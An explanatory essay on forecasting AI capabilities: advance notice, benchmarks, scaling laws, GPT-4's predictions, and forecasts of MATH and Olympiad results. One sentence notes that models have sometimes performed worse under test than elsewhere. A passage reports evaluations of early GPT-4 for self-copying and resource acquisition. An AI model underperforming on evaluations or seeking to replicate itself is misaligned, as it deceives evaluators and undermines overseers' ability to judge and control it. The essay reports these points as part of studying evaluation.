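# How Much Advance Notice There Is of New AI Capabilities

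## What counts as advance notice of an AI capability

AI capability forecasting means predicting when AI systems will be able to perform a particular task, such as passing a medical licensing examination or breaking into a protected computer network without help. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, are usually in the best position to know, because they can test a new model on the task before outsiders have access to it. Everyone else relies on public evidence. Can outsiders tell that a capability is coming before it exists? Once it exists, how long does it take to become available to anyone who wants it?

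Advance notice matters to governments. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still describes its work as informing governments about the risks of advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

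People who defend hospitals, power grids and computer networks need notice because their remedies are slow. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner mentions retraining infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, all of which take more than a week. Employers can mostly wait until a capability is cheap and dependable, so the date it first appears in a laboratory matters less to them. Researchers who build tests for AI also need notice, or they end up testing new models on tasks that earlier models had already mastered.

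### Five dates

The date when AI became able to do something depends on which stage of the capability is meant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, separates the first existence of a capability from its use in common products and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since they are predicting different things. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted it. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so that gap is not a sound estimate for AI.

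Most of what matters for advance notice happens near the beginning of this sequence, and there it helps to tell five dates apart.

- The forecast date is the day on which public evidence first gave good reason to expect the capability soon. A careful outsider could have made the forecast then, whether or not anyone wrote it down.
- The feasible date is the day on which some existing system could do the task with the best prompting, tools and computing budget then known, even if nobody had tried.
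- The disclosed date is the day on which outsiders learn that a system can do it.
- The released date is the day on which people outside the company can use such a system, usually as a paid service on the company's own computers.
- The widely available date is the day on which anyone can run a model with the capability cheaply, or download one. A model that anyone can download is an open-weight model, the weights being the numbers that training has set.

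*Advance notice* runs from the forecast date to the feasible date. The *disclosure lag* runs from the feasible date to the disclosed date. The *diffusion lag* runs from the first public demonstration of the capability in a closed model (one that stays on its maker's computers) to the date the capability is widely available.

Suppose the capability is repairing a certain class of fault in banking software in four out of five attempts. The table gives two invented histories of this capability.

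| | Somebody was watching | Nobody had tested |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | month 0 | month 15 |
| Feasible | month 9 | month 9 |
| Disclosed | month 12 | month 15 |
| Released | month 14 | month 10 |
| Widely available | month 22 | month 17 |
| Advance notice | 9 months | −6 months |
| Disclosure lag | 3 months | 6 months |
| Diffusion lag | 10 months | 2 months |

In the left-hand history, scores on public tests of software repair have been rising, and by month 0 a reasonable observer would expect the capability within a year. A laboratory has it in month 9, announces it in month 12 and sells it from month 14. An open-weight model matches it in month 22. A bank that acts on the public scores at month 0 has 22 months to prepare before the open-weight model arrives, or ten if it waits for the announcement.

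In the right-hand history, no public test covers this kind of repair. A model that can do it goes on sale in month 10, and no one notices that it can. In month 15 a university group tries the task and succeeds, using prompting methods that were already common in month 9. This first evidence arrives six months after the task became feasible, so the notice is negative. (If the group had needed a prompting method that it invented in month 15, the feasible date would also be month 15 and the notice would be zero.) The bank now has two months before anyone can download a model with this capability. Toner calls the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Here, most of that buffer had passed before anyone knew the capability existed.

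Outsiders almost never observe the feasible date. A published success shows only that the capability was feasible by the day of publication. The capability may have been feasible earlier, perhaps much earlier. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Using the publication date as the feasible date therefore overstates the advance notice and understates the disclosure lag.

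### Which milestone?

All five dates depend on what the system has to do. A usable milestone needs a specific task or score and a specified reliability, so that people can agree on the day a system first reached it. Many milestones are scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Researchers run different models on the same benchmark, say 500 exam questions, and compare the share each gets right.

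Benchmark scores are appealing mostly because they are easy to date, but people usually care about when a model can do real work, which is harder to pin down. Bengio and colleagues note that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. They cite a study in which an AI agent's code ran correctly but needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Scores are also too high when the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. They can be too low as well, since models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under test than elsewhere, so a low score is weak evidence that a capability is absent.

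Whether a system "can do" a task also depends on how reliably it must succeed. According to the same review, the best systems at the end of 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. For success four times out of five, the tasks had to be much shorter, at about 25 minutes. Neither success rate is the correct one, because how much failure is acceptable depends on the use. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs automatically can accept ninety-nine failures for one success, and so can someone trying to break into a network if the failures go unnoticed, but a payroll department cannot.

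Effort matters as well. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a preprint by a single independent author, sets out what goes into a score. In simplified form:

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, p is the prompting and tools, r is the computing budget for answering, j is the method of marking, and ε is chance. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. Costa does not estimate the equation and offers it as a way to keep track of assumptions, but it shows that the score can rise because somebody increased r or found a better p, while θ stayed the same. A laboratory that lets a model make a thousand attempts at a problem may reach a milestone long before an ordinary customer, who pays for one attempt, sees similar performance. A forecast that doesn't specify the computing budget could refer to either date.

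Finally, a capability can be available to anyone years before many people use it. Bengio and colleagues report that programming assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, training and fitting into clinics. The date of availability is more useful to someone worried about misuse, since a single determined user may be enough, while the date of common use is more useful to a ministry of labour.

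### What outsiders can watch

Computing power is a very early sign, because somebody has to pay for the chips and build the data centres before the model can exist. Analysts measure a model's *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, in FLOP. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Researchers have also found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and performance. But these describe performance on technical measures, so a forecaster still has to guess which particular tasks a better model will be able to do. Public estimates of training compute are also becoming scarcer. In a sample of 62 models that Costa chose, all 35 open-weight models had an estimate, but only eight of the 27 closed models did, and none of those eight were from 2026. Training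 compute also excludes *inference compute*, the computation a finished model uses to answer, which has become an important source of improvement.

Benchmark trends are more direct evidence of the capability itself. If scores have gone from 20% to 35% to 50% over three rounds of models, an observer can cautiously extend the trend. This works only in the middle of the scale. When a test is so hard that every model scores near zero, the scores are at the *floor*, and models can improve a good deal without scoring visibly higher. Near the maximum, the test reaches *saturation* and can no longer separate a good model from a much better one. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Researchers then write a harder version, which causes a break in the trend that is easy to miss. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of a test by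 METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. A doubling of the measured length on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Seven models give only a loose estimate, but an analyst who simply joined the two series would risk mistaking the effect of the new test for a change in the rate of progress. Some abilities also improve suddenly, with very little earlier trend to extend. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

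People's forecasts can draw on information that compute figures and benchmark scores leave out. Researchers collect them through expert surveys, websites where the public submits predictions, and markets where people bet on outcomes. A good question names an event and a deadline precisely enough that everyone can later agree on the answer. Readers also have to understand the question as intended, because small changes in wording can shift the answers by decades. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the middle estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. The middle estimate for the full automation of labour, which sounds to many readers like nearly the same event, was 2116.

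Such forecasts come in two common forms. A *probability forecast* gives the probability of an event, such as a 20% chance that some AI system passes a given test by the end of next year. If one does pass, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. A forecaster can be judged by collecting many predictions and checking whether about a fifth of the "20%" events happened.

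A *median forecast* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people expect a capability in 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2030, while the average is 2036 because the one very late answer raises it. One person's forecast can also have a median, which is the date by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In both cases, the median doesn't show how spread out the dates are. A planner who hears only "2030" doesn't learn that the five people disagreed and that two of them expected the capability sooner.

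### The range of possible progress to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, draws on evidence published before December 2025. It states that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will gain specific capabilities, and that current benchmarks often represent real-world ability badly. So even a perfect forecast of next year's benchmark scores would leave a government unsure what the systems could do outside the tests.

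The review takes four scenarios for the years to 2030 from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, and treats all four as plausible. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 quickly do many tasks that take a person hours, but they are unreliable and need a lot of supervision. If progress slows, they are useful assistants. If it continues at its recent rate, they can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers a similar range, with five scenarios grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off.

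Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts about which of the four scenarios is most likely. They cite a pilot study of one fast scenario, in which, over the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Uncertainty about the pace of the whole field does not determine how much notice there is of a specific ability. A forecaster with no idea which scenario will happen may see the score on a particular test climbing and correctly predict next year's result. Overall progress can also stay on trend while an ability appears that nobody had thought to test.

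## What GPT-4's training compute revealed in advance

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated American bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described how the company had predicted part of GPT-4's performance before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

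GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release, and OpenAI spent the time in between testing it and changing how it behaved. Most of its exam ability probably dates from August. OpenAI compared the model after its main training, which consists of predicting text, with the version it had trained further on human feedback, and the two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The disclosure lag for those exams was therefore about seven months. The model did improve in other ways before release. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested early versions and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources, but it did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems.

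Some people outside OpenAI knew about the model much sooner than the public. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe it in August 2022, and eventually worked with more than 50. That year, Bill Gates had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit, without training it for the questions. According to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*, he expected this to take two or three years, but it took a few months. Zee News quotes his account of a September meeting at which the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Gates called the model only "GPT", but it was probably an early GPT-4.

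Passing the AP Biology exam may not have required GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which had finished training in early 2022, scored a 4 out of 5 in OpenAI's tests, and a 3 normally counts as a pass. So Gates may have allowed two or three years for something a model could already do.

### How a scaling law works

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

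Researchers have found that this average falls in a regular way as they spend more computing power on training. OpenAI used the following form of the relationship:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody can be certain which name a novelist will give the next character. The values of a, b and c depend on the data and the training method, so engineers have to find them by training small models and fitting the curve to the results.

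Suppose a company trains three small models with the same method it plans to use for a large one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Compute, as a share of the planned run | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.91 |
| 1/100,000 | 2.53 |
| 1/10,000 | 2.22 |
| 1 (the planned run) | predicted: 1.50 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.38 and the next by 0.31, about four-fifths as much. If each of the four remaining tenfold increases also brings four-fifths of the previous gain, they will lower the loss by about 0.24, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12. Subtracting these from 2.22 gives a predicted loss of 1.50 for the planned run. In the formula, with C measured as a share of the planned run's compute, a is 0.5, b is about −0.097 and c is 1. The three small runs together used about one nine-thousandth as much compute as the large one.

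### What OpenAI predicted, and what it left out

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of loss against training compute to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, to rule out text that the models might have memorised. The predicted loss was very close to the actual one.

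Few people care about the loss on OpenAI's internal code, so the company also tried to predict something closer to a useful ability. HumanEval is a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. The *pass rate* on a problem is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a group of problems P, and found roughly this relationship:

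−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The constants α and k are positive, so as compute grows, the left-hand side falls towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%. Suppose the left-hand side starts at 4.6, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 1%, and halves with each hundredfold increase in compute. After one increase it is 2.3, for a pass rate of 10%, and after another it is 1.15, for a pass rate of about 32%. The pass rate gains nine points and then 22, even though the left-hand side halves each time.

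OpenAI fitted the relationship to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

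The method gives no advance notice of abilities that small models never show, because there are no data points to fit a curve to. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who tries it 1,000 times will most likely see no success. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every one of its small models had solved at least once, and predicted how quickly an ability those models already had, however weak, would grow.

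Earlier models also got worse at some tasks as they grew. One was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible without being swayed by its outcome. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a decline. OpenAI listed this among the capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

The exam results show how unevenly a better model can improve. The predictions that OpenAI published cover none of these exams.

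| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| LeetCode programming problems, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |

Someone who knew GPT-4's loss to three decimal places would still not have known that it would jump from a failing calculus student to a good one and gain nothing in English literature. (The two models differ in more than compute, so the table isn't a clean test of scaling.)

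### An outsider's attempt

People outside OpenAI knew neither the results of the small runs nor GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI withheld the compute figure, along with the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It published its predictions only with the finished model, so they gave the public no advance notice. OpenAI itself could predict GPT-4's loss between 11 and 14 months before the release, if training took four to seven months, as one outside estimate has it.

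That estimate comes from a forecaster who tried to do with public information what OpenAI had done with private runs. The forecaster published predictions about GPT-4 in February 2023, a month before its release, and later scored them in *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4*. They included a predicted score on MMLU, a benchmark that has 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4*. To predict the score, the forecaster guessed GPT-4's training compute, used published scaling laws to turn the guess into a loss, and then turned the loss into an MMLU score with a straight line fitted to earlier models.

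The forecaster guessed 5.6 × 10^24 operations for GPT-4's training compute, about a quarter of a later outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25. The forecaster had expected OpenAI to use between 2,000 and 15,000 chips, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, puts the number at 25,000. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with the predicted 79.4%.

The forecast correctly predicted that GPT-4 would beat the previous record of 75.2%, although GPT-3 had scored only 43.9%. The forecaster put the error at 8.1% and called the prediction fairly accurate. A commenter objected that near the top of the scale it makes more sense to count mistakes. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong, so the forecast predicted about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made. The commenter's measure is better because a small difference in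 success rate near the top of the scale can mean a large difference in failures, as it does between an airline with a 99% safety record and one with a 99.9999% record.

On the forecaster's own fit, a score of 86.4% corresponds to a loss of about 1.85, but the forecast had assumed 1.87. That difference of about 1% in the loss changed the predicted exam score by seven points. An accurate forecast of the loss can therefore still produce an inaccurate forecast of the score, even when the two are linearly related.

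The timing was also off. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put the chance of a release by May 2023 at 50%, and the forecaster had expected one around the middle of the year. The model had already existed for six months when the predictions appeared. The forecaster thinks that much the same post could have come out in early 2021, about 18 months before GPT-4 finished training, since most of its data dated from 2020 and 2021. That's a reasonable claim about the MMLU score, though the forecaster made it after seeing the result. A writer in 2021 would also have needed to guess how much compute OpenAI would buy and when, and the February 2023 forecast got the amount wrong by a factor of four even with two more years of information.

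### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the task about once in a hundred attempts, and would probably score zero on a test with 50 such tasks. At 90% per step, the model completes the task with probability 0.90^20, or 12%, and at 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. Someone tracking only completed tasks would therefore see almost no progress for a long time and then a steep climb, but the earlier improvement would be visible in the success rate per step.

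The arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't repair them. A model that checks its own work will do better than 12%. But many useful tasks roughly fit these assumptions, including doing long calculations and writing most computer programs.

Researchers disagree about how much of the apparent suddenness in AI comes from effects of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from how researchers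 marked the answers. In arithmetic, for example, if a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, scores stay near zero and then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose gradually with model size.

A capability can jump on a strict score while improving steadily on a more gradual one, and both measures matter to a forecaster. A payroll clerk can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so for the clerk the jump is real. The gradual measure can give a warning while the strict score is still zero, but only if someone has thought of the task in advance, tested several generations of models on it, and worked out how partial success turns into complete success. OpenAI's logarithm of the pass rate was a measure of this kind. Even so, OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4's risks stated that "novel capabilities often emerge in more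 powerful models" and named long-term planning as a particular concern.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) traces the unpredictability of scores on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, to the probability that a model puts on the wrong answers. Suppose a question has options A to D and A is correct. A model that gives A a probability of 0.3 gets the mark if B, C and D have 0.1 each, with the rest going to other text. A better-informed model might give A 0.4 but B 0.45, and lose the mark. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with compute, as well as that of the right answer, and this depends on which wrong answers the question's writer chose.

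### Signs inside a model during training

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims that researchers can forecast a sudden ability from a model's internals during training. It studies *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If "Mr Dursley" has occurred once, a model with induction will predict "Dursley" after the next "Mr". Earlier research had found that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. Howe tested whether the time this component forms predicts when induction appears.

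The main experiment used 45 tiny models with two layers or fewer, trained on an artificial language. Induction could develop in 30 of them, and Howe made it impossible in the other 15 so that false alarms could be counted. The early component appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, about 15% of the run. Howe calibrated the rule on 15 of the 30 models, then predicted a 300-step window for each of the other 15, and induction arrived inside the window in all of them. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when induction was already arriving. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups, where it was right for all ten models in one and nine of ten in the other.

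The warning sign failed in another test that Howe designed to break it. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the early component formed in all ten models that could never learn induction, giving ten false alarms. Requiring a second sign as well eliminated them. The length of the warning also changed by more than a factor of two when Howe altered the training settings, although the component reliably formed about 84% of the way to the event.

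These results are careful, but their scale is very small. Howe also found the same order of events in public models that other groups had trained, but the Pythia models among them have between 70 million and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Induction is also unusually well understood. Nobody has a comparable list of precursors for finding flaws in software or planning an experiment, so nobody would know what to watch for. Even if the method matures, it requires access to a model at many points during its training, which a laboratory has but the public does not.

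### Compute as a public sign today

Outsiders can still watch data centers being built. A company that wants to train a much larger model first has to obtain chips and electricity, and beyond a certain size it can't rent them. Epoch AI has estimated how long each stage of this process takes.

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
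| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of lead time, though Epoch AI allows that it might add only a few months. Companies in a hurry can also build faster than usual. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Still, outside observers tend to get more notice as projects grow. When GPT-4 needed 25,000 chips, OpenAI could use a cluster belonging to Microsoft, and few people would have noticed. A project that needs its own power station is hard to hide and may be visible two years before it produces a model.

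An outsider can estimate a laboratory's total computing equipment by counting data centres, but has to guess what share will go to training, because the same chips can run experiments or serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total stock of computing equipment was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025. Training compute for the largest models could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because laboratories could devote a larger share of their equipment to training.

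More training compute doesn't always mean a more capable model, either. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. Better training methods and more inference compute can make up the difference. A forecaster who expected the next big improvement to come from the largest training run would have picked GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5.

Sarma and colleagues think that compute trends have real predictive value for AI forecasting because they follow from the economics of hardware, and that capital investment does too because investors are risking their own money. That seems right for the general direction of progress over a few years. But to forecast a specific ability, an outsider has to connect compute to results, and there is very little public data for doing this. Most of the closed models in the sample that Costa assembled up to August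 2026 lack a public estimate of training compute. METR has measured how long a task a model can complete, called its *time horizon*, for 26 models, all closed. Only seven of the 62 models in the sample had both figures.

Costa draws a line through these seven models but warns against relying on it. The seven cluster in one period, and the line can't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, better data or more effort spent on each answer. Companies choose what to disclose, so the gaps aren't random. Costa picked the 62 models by hand, so the exact proportions don't describe the whole industry. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the collection's 71 measurements of results, and a flaw in its tasks would affect all 52. Laboratories may hold far more complete records of their own models. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of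 capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same. Such predictions would help the public if companies published them before training.

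## Competition mathematics, from failed forecasts to perfect scores

Competition mathematics is one of the few areas of AI where forecasters have published numerical predictions for several years running and the predictions have been checked against results at a fixed deadline. The first of these forecasts date from August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned them for four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of contest problems that his research group had released. The problems are not multiple choice, and Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50%. The best model at the time scored 6.9%.

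*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the contest and its first results. Professional forecasters on the website Hypermind predicted the highest score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The forecasters gave probability distributions, and the payment rule rewarded them for reporting what they believed. Their central estimate for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7%.

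The record on that date was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution, set by Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. The forecasters had expected a score just above 50% in 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as surprisingly high. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, predicting 57.1% when the record was about 68%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

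Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made some of them look overconfident. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast with no such limit from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026. Specialists probably wouldn't have done better. When Steinhardt's group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

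Google happened to publish Minerva's score on the day the question closed. In his follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) describes it as raising the record from 7% to 50%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the answer would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Their forecast for 2025 is a fairer test of their judgement, and it put the score they expected three years too late.

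A commenter on the first post argued that the forecasters should have spread their probabilities more widely. As the commenter remembered it, researchers had published results for only two set-ups by mid-2021, one using GPT-2 and one using GPT-3, and neither had the model reason step by step. A score near the floor after two attempts is weak evidence about what the tenth attempt will achieve. The commenter also mentioned LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Its best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. (The commenter admitted to having the benefit of hindsight.)

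### The second round

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. By then the record on MATH was 69.6%, which OpenAI achieved by training GPT-4 further on mathematics. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so he had expected slightly more. The result was also within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a crowd median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, so its forecasters were somewhat too optimistic. OpenAI had also described a method that scored about ten points higher, which would have been close to the Metaculus median, but it relied on data that the question's rules excluded.

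So forecasters had corrected themselves on MATH, though the question was also easier this time because Minerva had raised the score from near the bottom of the scale to the middle. On MMLU they were still too pessimistic. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, and GPT-4's 86.4% was again far outside the predicted range. Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that 72.5% looked too low, since combining the techniques behind two published models would already give about 74.2%. He used a similar approach for MATH, adding up the effects of improvements that seemed likely, and could easily imagine a gain of 14 points in a year. The actual gain was bigger, partly because he had forgotten that future models would have more training data as well as more parameters.

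Hypermind accepted forecasts until 14 August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, so a few people could soon look up a number that outsiders had been trying to predict. One participant later wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question, having known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

MATH didn't stay useful for much longer. The Metaculus median forecast for 2025 rose to 97.2%, while the first forecasters had expected a little over 50% for that year.

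### A bet about gold medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school pupils, held every July. Contestants attempt six problems over two papers of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The problems require written proofs, so guessing the right answer earns little. They are new each year, so a model can't have been trained on them.

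In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who write about the risks of AI, argued about when an AI would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their probabilities. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and perhaps 20% that one would reach bronze or silver.

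They staked only their credibility. Christiano measured this in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men had given to whatever happened:

- If an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit means an observer who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Some commenters thought this was far too much for one question that neither man had spent much time on, and Christiano largely agreed. Both forecasters had thought gold was unlikely.

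Christiano said there was hardly any trend to extrapolate and few people had worked on getting computers to prove theorems. Some of his readers gave higher numbers. One guessed that most people in deep learning would say more than 16%, and another said 30%. A small play-money market was at 58% before a reader bet it down to 40%. More formal forecasts were closer to Christiano's. Participants in a large forecasting tournament in 2022 gave gold by 2025 a probability between 2.3% and 8.6%. Minerva's result seems to have changed few minds about the Olympiad. A commenter on Steinhardt's first post was surprised that the Metaculus date for an IMO gold had barely moved.

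Whether an AI wins a gold medal depends partly on which problems are set, because some suit a machine better than others. One commenter on the bet, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, wrote that a specialised system might have scored 35 points at the 2015 Olympiad without being remotely able to solve the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics. The bet allowed an AI four Olympiads to try, so it needed a favourable set of problems at only one of them.

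### The silver result as a warning

By April 2024, a system that combined a language model with older algebraic methods could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the 25.9 a human gold medallist typically solves. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points.

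The systems had not worked under contest conditions. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that the problems first had to be translated into a formal language that a computer can check. The systems also took two to three days, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

Even so, one more solved problem would have brought the score to 35, which was enough for gold in both 2025 and 2026. From July 2024, outsiders had good reason to expect a gold within a year or two, and the market on Christiano's bet rose to 69%. This gave about a year of advance notice, and the warning was easy to understand because it was measured on the same scale as the milestone.

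The silver gave less warning of what kind of system would win gold. AlphaProof was a specialised prover, but the systems that reached gold a year later were language models that read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary prose. Outsiders also had little chance to study how AlphaProof worked. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) dates the full scientific description to November 2025, sixteen months after the result.

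### Gold in 2025, and who marked it

On 19 July 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that the model worked under the contestants' time limits, with no tools or internet access. The claimed score was 35. Two days later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Both systems solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, which only six of the 630 human contestants fully solved.

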